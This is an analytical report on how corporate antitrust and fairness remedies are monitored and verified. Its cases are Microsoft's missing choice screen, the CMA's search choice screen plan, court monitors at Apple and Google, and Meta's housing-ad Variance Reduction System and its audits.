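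In May 2011 the choice screen went missing from Windows 7 Service Pack 1, an updated version of the operating system. According to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*, Microsoft told the Commission at the end of that year that it was keeping its promise. The screen had by then been missing for about seven months, and it stayed missing until July 2012, when Microsoft disclosed the fault and called it a technical error.

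Microsoft first estimated that up to 28 million computers might be affected. The Commission later said about 15 million users had missed the screen, and in March 2013 it fined the company €561 million, or about €37 for each of those users (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2013). Microsoft acknowledged the failure and said it had changed its processes to prevent a repeat.

Microsoft's report could have been an honest mistake. Someone at head office may have known that engineers had built the screen and that millions of people had used it, and assumed it was still there. The screen worked when Microsoft introduced it, but an update later broke it for one group of users, so a successful test in 2010 could not have detected the failure.

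Users were unlikely to report the missing choice screen, because people rarely complain about not seeing something they did not know to expect. Makers of rival browsers might have noticed a drop in downloads, but it could have had many other causes.

The Commission could have found this fault without a trustee or any source code. If the faulty version was on a tenth of the computers that should have shown the screen, officials who checked 29 of those computers at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one without it (1 − 0.9^29). Testing one computer with each current version of Windows would have been even better. If the fault affected every copy of Service Pack 1, a single computer running it would have been enough. Officials would have had to set up each test computer so that the screen should appear, and repeat the test after each major update.

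This case shows that a company's report can be wrong even about whether a control exists, which is the easiest claim to check. It is only one case, so it is not evidence of how often companies' reports are wrong.

### A new choice screen for AI assistants

Google voluntarily shows a choice screen to some Android users in the UK, and a large majority of them have picked Google in every month since April 2020. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, proposed a compulsory screen covering more devices. In September the CMA (2026) revised the plan to let AI assistants compete for a place on the screen, because people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity for search.

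Under the revised plan, people would choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and would get a yearly prompt about their choice. On desktop computers and Apple devices, Chrome would also offer to let them try a rival service for a week or more, as Rijo reported in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (2026).

The screen would have room for 12 services. If more qualified, Google would show the five most popular and seven drawn at random from the rest, according to *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026). With 25 qualifying services, each of the 20 outside the top five would appear on 35% of screens (7/20). Google would measure popularity by something like app downloads for the first six months, and after that by how often people select each service on the screen.

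The formula for popularity would matter. Suppose 4% of the people who see a small search engine choose it. If it appears on 35% of screens, it gets 1.4% of all selections (0.35 × 0.04). A larger rival that appears on every screen and that 2% of viewers choose gets 2%. Ranking services by total selections would therefore keep the less attractive one in the top five. Dividing each service's selections by the number of times it appeared would avoid this.

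DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival to Google in search, told the CMA that the selection rules would favour Google and the makers of the biggest AI apps. It also objected that about 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the screen, and that users could dismiss the annual notification. DuckDuckGo would benefit from more frequent screens, but its point about coverage is important because Google could truthfully report that every phone covered by the rule had shown the screen, even if most phones in use had not.

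Google would also run the process that decides which services qualify, so it would be judging its own competitors. It opposes including AI assistants, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants broader eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). Two respondents to the January consultation had argued that AI services would be bad at navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website, such as a bank's login page. Google could test this by running each query several times, since AI answers vary. It would be fairest to put Google's own search engine through the same test. In January, the CMA proposed that Google copy it on every rejection letter within five working days, which would at least let officials spot a pattern in the rejections.

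### How the CMA would check the screen

In the September version, Google would report to the CMA as often as it does on the publisher opt-out. Under the January draft, which describes the monitoring in more detail, Google would submit a plan within a month, as with the opt-out. It would also notify the CMA of changes to the screen before releasing them and share its user-testing plans and findings. Each report would include screenshots of changes to the process for choosing a search service, and Google would publish a non-confidential version at the same time.

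The CMA said it would also consider behavioural audits, in which testers follow the steps a user would take and look for designs that steer the choice. Its staff had already done something similar in December 2025, when they photographed each stage of changing Chrome's search engine on a Samsung phone. The CMA found that the process takes four to six steps, depending on the device. A routine check of this kind would probably have caught Microsoft's missing choice screen. Mozilla (2026), a browser maker with experience of choice screens in the EU and Japan, also stressed the importance of user testing in its response to the CMA.

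The most useful figures in the January draft are probably the number of devices that should have shown the screen and the number that did. If Microsoft had reported these separately for each version of Windows, the number of Service Pack 1 devices that showed the screen would have been at or near zero from the first month. But Google would supply both figures. If a software fault misclassified some phones as ineligible, they would be missing from both counts and the two figures would still match. The CMA could guard against this by comparing Google's count of eligible devices with outside estimates, such as phone sales.

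Google would also have to give rivals some evidence of their own, through an interface that lets a qualifying search service check whether it is a user's default. Suppose Google reported that 100,000 people had chosen a service, but the interface showed it as the default for only 60,000 of them. Some of the others might have changed their minds or not yet used the service, but the gap would give the CMA a reason to ask whether the setting had failed.

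None of these checks would show whether the screen increases competition. If most people keep choosing Google, counting selections cannot show whether they prefer it, are picking the name they recognise, or are being steered towards it by the screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) argues that the CMA's proposals, taken as a whole, would fail to promote open choice between search services.

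The random draw could help because it would work as an experiment. If a service appears on 35% of 100,000 screens, the CMA could compare the 35,000 people who saw it with the 65,000 who did not. If about 90% of people choose Google, the standard error of the difference in Google's share between the groups would be about 0.2 percentage points, so a half-point drop when the rival appears would be detectable. The CMA could learn which rivals take users from Google and which mostly take them from each other. It would need a record of which services appeared on each screen and what the user chose, but the January draft would require only a breakdown of selections. It would also need later data on defaults to see whether people kept the service they had picked.

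The CMA published the responses to its September proposals on 26 October. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reported on 5 November that the CMA was still analysing them. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026, so it can still add these records to what Google must report.

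## Court-appointed monitors for Apple and Google

Judges imposed monitors on Apple and Google after the companies lost antitrust trials, whereas Microsoft agreed to its technical committee in a settlement. Apple's monitor was a lawyer who reviewed the company's compliance policies and training, while Google's are five experts with a right to inspect its source code. Both companies have argued over their monitors' pay and powers.

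### Michael Bromwich at Apple

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction of 5 September ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training, and provided for an outside monitor to review them. The Justice Department and 33 states, which had brought the case, recommended candidates. Apple could object to them but could not nominate anyone, according to the legal research service Midpage (2015). On 16 October Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department (Cote, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*, 2015).

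Bromwich began work six days later. Apple complained that this was premature and that he was exceeding his mandate, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Gruber (2015). The injunction told him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so Apple could reasonably argue that its policies before then were outside his mandate. But a monitor can judge a training course better if he already knows how the company negotiates its deals.

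Apple also objected to Bromwich's fees. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, with slightly lower rates for his team, and the fees for his first two weeks came to $138,432, Courthouse News reported. That equals about 109 hours at his own rate, and a full year at the same pace would cost $3.6 million.

Apple could easily afford this, but it reasonably objected to the incentive. A monitor paid by the hour earns more if he interviews another executive or asks for another box of documents. The plaintiffs have no reason to restrain him, because they want a thorough inquiry and don't pay for it. Only the judge can stop him, and she cannot easily tell which interviews are necessary. A fixed fee would instead tempt him to skip interviews to save time. A court could reduce both problems by approving a budget and a work plan for each stage.

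The two sides also fought over access. In December 2013 Bromwich complained to the court in a sworn statement that Apple was delaying interviews and documents. Apple thought a review of its training did not require long conversations with its most senior people. But senior executives had negotiated the illegal deals, so a monitor had good reason to ask them what they now understood about the law.

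Apple asked Cote's court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, to suspend the monitorship and disqualify Bromwich. The court refused, finding no sign that Apple would suffer irreparable harm. In February 2014 the appeals court also declined to suspend his work, but its one-page order limited the documents and interviews he could demand, according to Constantine Cannon's *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In “Losing” Appellate Challenge*.

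In its full ruling on 28 May 2015, the appeals court left Bromwich in place, mainly because appeals courts defer to trial judges on such decisions and the record was limited. But Judge Dennis Jacobs, who wrote the opinion, said that some of Apple's allegations "give pause". Bromwich had filed his sworn statement together with the plaintiffs' brief against Apple, which Jacobs thought looked like "the opposite of best practice for a court-appointed monitor". Elmer-DeWitt (2015), in *Here’s where Apple’s antitrust monitor crossed the line*, was struck by how many ways the court found to criticise him. The court also released a letter disclosing his fees, according to Justia's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015).

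Another judge on the panel, Jesse Furman, put some of the blame on Apple, saying the company "largely sat on its hands" while the relationship deteriorated (Reuters, 2015). Apple had legitimate complaints, but it could have raised them with Cote sooner.

The criticism of Bromwich's statement points to a problem for monitors who are refused interviews. They have to tell someone, and the plaintiffs are the ones who can enforce the order. But if a monitor helps the plaintiffs argue their case, the company has reason to treat him as their investigator and tell him less. He could avoid this by reporting refusals to the judge and sending both sides the same report.

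When the appeals court ruled, Bromwich had less than five months of his two-year term left. He delivered his last half-yearly report in October 2015. The public version, *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (Bromwich, 2015), runs to 144 pages. The Justice Department told the court that Apple's policies had improved enough that no extension was needed, and the monitorship ended that month. Bromwich could check whether Apple had written sensible policies and trained its staff, but not whether an executive would refuse another illegal deal.

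### Google's technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive agreements with companies that distribute its search engine. In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025 he refused to make Google sell Chrome but required it to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results and ads. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, set out these obligations in detail and created a five-person technical committee to help enforce them.

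The Justice Department selects the committee's chair. Google and a group of states led by Colorado each select one member, and those three members choose the other two by majority vote. The two members chosen by the plaintiffs can therefore fill both of those seats without the agreement of Google's choice. Microsoft had more influence over its committee, because its nominee and the plaintiffs' nominee had to agree on the third member.

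The members must be experts in some combination of fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. Unless the court makes an exception, they cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, and they cannot work for one while they serve or for a year afterwards. Six months is a short gap, since a former Google manager may still have friends at the company and own its shares. A general ban on conflicts of interest covers such cases, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the conflict.

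The committee can interview any Google employee, copy documents and get reasonable access to any system that staff can use. It can also study and experiment with Google's source code and algorithms. Unlike under the Microsoft settlement, the plaintiffs can use the committee's reports as evidence when they enforce the judgment. Nobody can make the members testify, so Google has to answer a critical report without questioning them under oath.

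Google pays for all of this and can do little to dispute the charges. It has ten days after an invoice arrives to object, must put the disputed sum in escrow and has to prove that the charge is unreasonable. If the committee spent $60,000 on lawyers to defend a $50,000 invoice and lost, Google would normally still have to pay the $60,000. These rules protect the committee if Google tries to withhold funding, but they also discourage Google from contesting a bill that is too high. The plaintiffs must approve the committee's expenses, though they again have no money of their own at stake.

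The committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, then every six months. Its reports are confidential, and its members may not make public statements about their work. Google's trade secrets justify some of this secrecy, but outsiders will learn the committee's findings only if the plaintiffs or the court disclose them.

### Who gets the data, and when it is safe

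A company must become a "Qualified Competitor" before it can receive Google's data. To qualify, it must meet security standards recommended by the committee, agree to regular audits, present a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. The plaintiffs decide whether a company qualifies, in consultation with the committee.

Google wanted each company to requalify every year because it feared that one might get the data, abandon its plan to compete and then misuse the data. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred to rely on audits. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that the damage might already have happened by the time someone had cause for an audit.

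The user data needs protection before Google hands it over, because a list of searches can reveal a person's illness or home address. The plaintiffs, again consulting the committee, decide what safeguards to apply, and Google has up to six months to build them. Under the judgment, the work is complete only when the plaintiffs, after consulting the committee, determine that the technology is "fully functional". The plaintiffs therefore have much more control than the CMA has over the publisher opt-out.

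The committee will need to test whether the safeguards prevent someone from working out who made a search, and whether they leave the data useful to competitors. For example, deleting every query that only a few people typed would protect privacy well, but a small search engine probably needs the most help with unusual queries. Google has a commercial reason to prefer safeguards that remove too much. The committee could ask one team to try to identify people in a sample of the data, and another to measure whether a search engine gives better answers after using it.

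The committee also advises on how quickly competitors must stop depending on Google. In the first year, a qualified company can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US queries. The limit then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set. The company must also send the committee audits of its use.

### How the judgment reaches AI products

Google's lawyers argued that generative AI should have looser rules because the original case was not about it. Mehta disagreed, because AI chatbots had become a serious threat to ordinary search engines since the trial and he did not want Google to repeat its illegal conduct with its Gemini assistant. The final judgment forbids Google from making phone makers distribute Gemini in order to get Google Maps, which Google's proposal would have allowed.

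The parties also disagreed about which AI products to cover. The plaintiffs' definition would have included any product that uses generative AI, even features that help people organise photos. Google's narrower terms might have left out AI products other than mobile apps. Mehta's definition covers a product if answering questions on a wide variety of topics, using a broad range of public information, is "among [its] principal functions". It names the Gemini app as an example, and AI Mode seems to fit too.

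A definition based on what a product does should last longer than a list of product names, but someone has to apply it. An email assistant might rewrite messages at first and later answer questions about medicine or history, and Google could still describe it as a writing tool. The committee could check a random sample of prompts, and if half were general questions, that description would be hard to defend.

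Under the remedies, a qualified company may use the shared data to serve people through an AI product as well as a search engine. Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble requalifying each year.

### A slow start

Mehta appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They could not begin until they had agreed on pay, confidentiality and legal protection. PYMNTS reported that the plaintiffs wanted three-year terms, while Google's lawyer argued for one year. Google also reportedly tried to reduce the members' pay and suggested the work be part-time, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press.

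The members had signed the agreements by 30 March, 68 days after their appointment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), by 4 May they had set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and received their first money from Google. They still had no access to source code, because Google had sent its first draft of the necessary agreement only on 14 April and the plaintiffs were reviewing it.

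Google was slow to help with the committee's security plan. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the members' request for an interview with an employee who knew about security standards. A month later, Google had still not named anyone, though it said it had found the right person. It was faster with other requests, and produced a first set of documents on its existing syndication deals within four days. The status report is the plaintiffs' account, although it includes information from Google's lawyers. The plaintiffs rejected Google's first choice of internal compliance officer and approved its second, Terry Morrison-Wells, in late March.

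The committee's last two members are Dirk Bergemann, a professor at Yale, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. In April, outsiders also tried to shape the committee's work with a blueprint, *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One contributor works for DuckDuckGo, which Mehta expects to qualify for Google's data.

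The parties then argued over how much Google could see of what competitors tell the committee. In the U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May, Google asked for everything the committee had "considered" before making a recommendation. The plaintiffs offered only the material the committee had relied on for the main points, without duplicates. They said companies were already worried that Google would find out they had spoken to the committee.

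Google's position had some merit. If six search engines sent the committee evidence about how quickly to lower the 40% limit, and the committee relied only on the two that wanted a slow reduction, the other four submissions might be the best argument against its recommendation. Google can ask for more material under the plaintiffs' rules, but it has to specify what it wants and why, which is difficult when it has not seen the documents. But if Google automatically received everything, many competitors might send nothing, and the committee would have to rely more on Google's own evidence.

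The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May mostly adopted the plaintiffs' rules. Judge Mehta thought that wider access would deter companies from speaking freely. But he refused the Colorado group's request for a complete ban on showing Google's lawyers the business plans of companies that apply for data. He will instead decide disputes as they arise. If Google asks for wider access to a company's information and the company does not reply, Google gets that access, so a small company that overlooks an email could lose some of its protection.

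Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee itself, May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The committee asked for clearer rules on its staff's legal exposure and future jobs. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August proposed protecting staff from having to testify about their work, but the parties were still discussing who would cover the staff's legal risks.

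They also proposed that members and staff should need the court's permission to work for certain companies within a year of leaving. The list includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The restriction makes it harder for someone to favour a future employer, but it will probably put off many of the engineers the committee most needs, because people who can read the code of a search engine or an AI model would have to give up a year of work at most of the leading companies in their field.

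Both sides have appealed. In July the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to toughen the remedies by stopping Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked to pause some of the remedies, but not the committee's work. In late October, Google told Mehta that the plaintiffs' proposals went beyond his remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

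As of early December 2026, no committee finding on Google's compliance is public. In May, the plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving data no earlier than late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. Hale (2026) reported in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* that a separate September ruling on Google's advertising technology also requires a monitor.

### One lawyer or five experts

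| | Apple's monitor | Google's technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The judge, on the plaintiffs' recommendation | Plaintiffs choose two and Google one; a majority of these chooses two more |
| Expertise | Law and investigations | Software, AI, economics, privacy and related fields |
| From appointment to starting work | 6 days | 68 days for the first three members |
| Cost | $138,432 in the first two weeks | Not public |
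| Regular reports | Public versions every six months | Confidential |

Google's committee looks somewhat more independent of the plaintiffs, because Google chooses one of its five members and the members can check each other's judgment. But the plaintiffs' nominees can form a majority, and the plaintiffs approve the staff and expenses. Neither design gives the company much say. That is reasonable after a court has found that the company broke the law, but it means the judge must take complaints about bias seriously.

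The committee needs technical expertise because a lawyer working alone could not tell whether Google had left some queries out of a dataset, whereas Bromwich could read a training manual without knowing how to program. The committee is likely to cost more than Bromwich did, since it has five members and needs engineers, secure computers and its own administrators. Its budget is not public, so outsiders cannot yet say how much more.

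Bromwich started much faster, but before the parties had settled the limits of his job, and they fought over those limits for about 19 months of his 24-month term. Google and the plaintiffs negotiated more of the terms first, which may prevent some later disputes but has not prevented all of them.

Delay also affects the two companies differently. Apple gained little from a late start because it had to revise its policies anyway. Google's judgment expires in February 2032 unless the court changes the date, so each month without data sharing means one less month of competition for Google. Mehta allowed for some delay when he chose a six-year term, because he expected the committee to take a year to set up. A safer rule would start the six years when the first competitor receives usable data.

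### What official studies found

The best official evidence on monitors comes from mergers. When two companies merge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may require them to sell a factory or a product line, and it sometimes appoints a monitor to check that they do so properly. In the late 1990s, FTC staff evaluated 35 orders from 1990 to 1994. According to the FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2015), the agency began to require monitors more often partly because of that study, especially in technology and pharmaceuticals. FTC staff evidently thought that monitors helped, but the change in practice doesn't show how much.

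A larger study by the FTC (2017) covered all 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, which affected 400 markets. The FTC examined 50 of the orders as case studies, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2017) calculates that close to 20% of these orders, or about 10 of the 50, failed to maintain or restore competition. The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* of 2005 was similar in size, covering 96 remedies from 40 decisions.

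These studies help explain how remedies fail, but they cannot measure the effect of monitors, because agencies choose which cases get one. Suppose an agency appoints monitors only in difficult cases, where 30% of remedies fail with a monitor and 40% would have failed without one. If 10% fail in the easy cases, remedies with monitors will fail three times as often as those without, even though the monitors prevented a quarter of the failures in the difficult cases. An agency could measure the effect by assigning monitors at random among similar cases, much as researchers did in an experiment on who picks and pays auditors.

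Merger remedies also differ from the orders against Apple and Google. Once a company has sold a factory, the monitor has little to check, and the buyer will usually complain if a machine is missing. Google has to supply data for years from systems it keeps changing, and a competitor may never know which queries were left out.

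## Meta's housing ads and an agreed fairness target

In a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to correct how its software distributes housing ads. The two sides set the share of ads that had to come close to a target audience. By contrast, the CMA set no maximum failure rate for Google's opt-out, and the plaintiffs in the Microsoft case asked only for "substantial" improvement. In every report the Department published, an outside reviewer found that Meta had met the target. Independent researchers later confirmed that the correction narrowed the gap it was meant to narrow, but also found that corrected ads reached fewer people.

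### How a neutral ad gets an unequal audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a broad audience, such as all adults near a vacant flat. The budget rarely covers everyone, so Meta's software decides who sees the ad. Each time there is a chance to show someone an ad, the software runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

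total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the software predicts more clicks from women, it will show the ad to more women, even though the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

The US housing department charged Meta with discrimination over its housing ads in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta had deliberately designed algorithms that relied on characteristics such as race and sex, and that their effects were unequal. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people similar to their existing customers. It also had to build the Variance Reduction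 System (VRS), which adjusts the delivery of housing ads while they run.

Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice settled before they had agreed how well the VRS must work. Under the Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta met the Department every month to discuss the system's development and test results, and worked towards proposing targets. Without agreed targets, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension. Meta therefore knew how its system performed before it committed to a target, and the Department relied on the results Meta presented.

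### Measuring the gap

The VRS compares a housing ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who sees the housing ad. Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads each person saw in those 30 days.

Suppose a landlord targets 500 men and 500 women. In the past month the men saw an average of 600 ads each and the women 900. Men account for 300,000 of the 750,000 ad views, or 40%, so the target for the landlord's ad is 40% men and 60% women, although the town has equal numbers of each. If 500 of the ad's first 2,000 views go to men and 1,500 to women, the shares are 25% and 75%. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

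½ × (|40% − 25%| + |60% − 75%|) = 15%

Meta would have to move 15% of the views, or 300, from women to men to match the target exactly. Moving 100 would reduce the variance to 10%, the looser of the two limits in the agreement.

Meta takes users' sex from what they put in their profiles. It does not ask their race, so it estimates this from their surname and area with a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black American is twice as likely as a White American to live in a certain area. The relative weights are 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so someone with that surname in that area has a 0.8/1.4, or 57%, chance of being Black. Meta assigns people to a group when the estimated probability reaches 50%, so it would count all of them as Black and be wrong about 43% of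 them.

A 60% threshold would leave all these people unclassified. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, tested this threshold on invented data in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The share of ads within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, and the share within a stricter 5% limit fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. The choice of threshold therefore affects the results, but by less than the margin by which Meta passed its race targets in that report.

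Meta also adds random noise to the counts for each racial group, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. If an ad had 20 views from Hispanic users, Meta might record 17 or 24. The noise makes little difference to an ad with thousands of views, but it complicates outside checks because Meta could blame it for any discrepancy. Imana and colleagues also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. They write that Meta did not give the reviewer the noise settings, although Guidehouse reports that the compliance agreement defines them. The public court letter that announced the targets does not include the settings.

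### Adjusting the bid

When the VRS finds a gap, it applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. In a made-up example, a landlord's ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the strongest rival ad scores 0.20.

| Viewer | Estimated action rate | Score before the adjustment | Bid multiplier | Score after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 2% | 0.25, wins | 0.7 | 0.19, loses |
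| A man | 1.2% | 0.17, loses | 1.3 | 0.206, wins |

Raising the bid for the man or lowering it for the woman narrows the gap. Raising it shows the ad to someone who would have missed it, while lowering it only takes the ad away from someone who would have seen it.

The software that chooses the direction of each adjustment uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest noisy measurement of the gap to predict which adjustment will narrow it. It does not receive the viewer's gender. Meta doesn't tell advertisers about the adjustments or what they cost.

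### The targets and Meta's results

The agreement sets targets for coverage, meaning the share of housing ads whose variance falls within a limit. In its letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 views, which the letter describes as the vast majority of housing ads:

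| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, first period | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race and ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race and ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

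The results for the first period come from Guidehouse's first report, which the US Department of Justice published. Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets, which covered all ads with at least 300 views.

In the first period, Meta had already beaten the August targets on three of the four measures. Either its engineers improved the system faster than expected, or the targets were not very demanding. The public documents don't give the share of housing ads that were within the limits before Meta introduced the VRS, so readers can't tell which explanation is right, or how much the VRS contributed to a coverage of 95%.

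### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Department consented, and Meta paid its fees. Researchers have tested the risks of this kind of arrangement in experiments on other auditors. The Department could have rejected Guidehouse and proposed its own candidate, and the court would have decided if the two sides still disagreed. Neither side could nominate a firm it had already consulted on the case. A nominee had to disclose any other work for Meta or the government in the previous five years, but that work did not automatically disqualify it.

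Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with a row for each housing ad. It contained the number of views by sex and estimated race in the eligible and actual audiences, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage and compared the results with Meta's. In the 2024 report, the difference was 0.0% on all eight measures.

This perfect match is weak evidence that the variance was correct, because Guidehouse applied the same formula as Meta to the same numbers. If Meta had wrongly recorded 100 views by women as views by men, both would have calculated the same wrong variance. Guidehouse did not have the data on individual users and views behind Meta's totals, and it ran no test ads. Imana and colleagues point out that it also received no information on what the VRS cost advertisers.

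To test parts of Meta's method, Guidehouse created 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional housing ads, which Meta ran through its sampling process and its method for estimating race. Meta measures the eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 people per ad, and Guidehouse found that the samples had the same mix of sex and race as random ones. This is good evidence that Meta's sampling and arithmetic were sound, but not that Meta supplied accurate counts of real views.

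For about 1.7% of ads, the total number of actual views differed by more than 20% depending on whether Meta counted by sex or by race, mostly because some people fell into an "unknown" category. To be cautious, Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all of these ads had failed. For ads with at least 300 views, coverage at the 10% race limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

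It was less strict about small samples, treating any sample of more than 385 people as large enough. A random sample of 385 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is as wide as the stricter limit. For a sample of 6,000, the margin is about 1.3 points. This probably had little effect on the result, since fewer than 0.5% of ads had a sample of 385 or less on any day.

If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the cause and work with Guidehouse on a solution. After two misses in a row, the Department could have started a formal dispute, with at least 60 days of talks before it could go to court. That would have been roughly a year after the problem began, counting two four-month periods, about two months for the second report, and the talks. The Department might have been able to act sooner under a general clause on violations, but the agreement doesn't say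 how that clause applies to a single missed target.

### An outside test with paired ads

Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova tested the VRS from outside Meta, with only the access any advertiser has. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label, for a day and with a $20 budget each time. Meta applies the VRS to ads labelled as housing, so the difference between the two runs should show its effect.

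Running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers used other ads and labelled them as housing. They chose six that they expected to reach unequal audiences, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter register, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta reports the region of people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers picked only Black voters in some regions and only White voters in others, and inferred race from region.

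They ran 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure sex. Without the housing label, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads met the stricter 5% limit without any correction.

These figures are partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average audience of the ads with the VRS and measured how far each ad's audience was from that average. If the VRS had skewed every ad's audience in the same way, this method would have missed it. But they also checked how many people on their lists Meta could match to accounts. About 43% of the matches were Black, compared with 42% of the average audience, which suggests the estimate was close.

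On average, the labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. A landlord whose budget would otherwise reach 10,000 potential tenants would reach about 980 fewer.

The housing label might change more than the VRS. The paired ads also went to different random audiences, where they may have faced different competition, so the researchers repeated each test on three audiences to reduce this problem. The average cost of the correction is therefore less certain than its effect on delivery by race, which appeared in every pair.

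They also labelled the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Meta had promised to extend the VRS to both types, although the settlement didn't require it.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit versions stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but the contrast is large. Meta had published no targets for job and credit ads, and the VRS had much less effect where no agreement applied.

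### Equal shares of a smaller audience

The settlement counts views instead of people. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators, Ebadolahi (2025) gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the target is equal views for men and women, the ad's variance is zero.

In the following invented example, 900 women and 600 men at first see an ad once each, but the target is an equal split. Each of the three corrections brings the variance to zero.

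| | Views by women and men | Variance | Women and men reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 900 and 600 | 10% | 900 and 600 |
| Show it to fewer women | 600 and 600 | 0% | 600 and 600 |
| Show it to the same men again | 750 and 750 | 0% | 750 and 600 |
| Show it to more men | 750 and 750 | 0% | 750 and 750 |

Only the last correction increases the number of men reached. The first is called levelling down because it makes the groups equal by taking from one without giving to the other.

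Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in six pairs of the hair-product ad. In four pairs, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw the ad when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain in the other. This ad normally goes mostly to Black women, so the VRS was expected to reduce their share. The results show that the VRS can shrink the audience in both groups, but not how often it does so for real housing ads, or whether Black families looking for a flat now see more of those ads.

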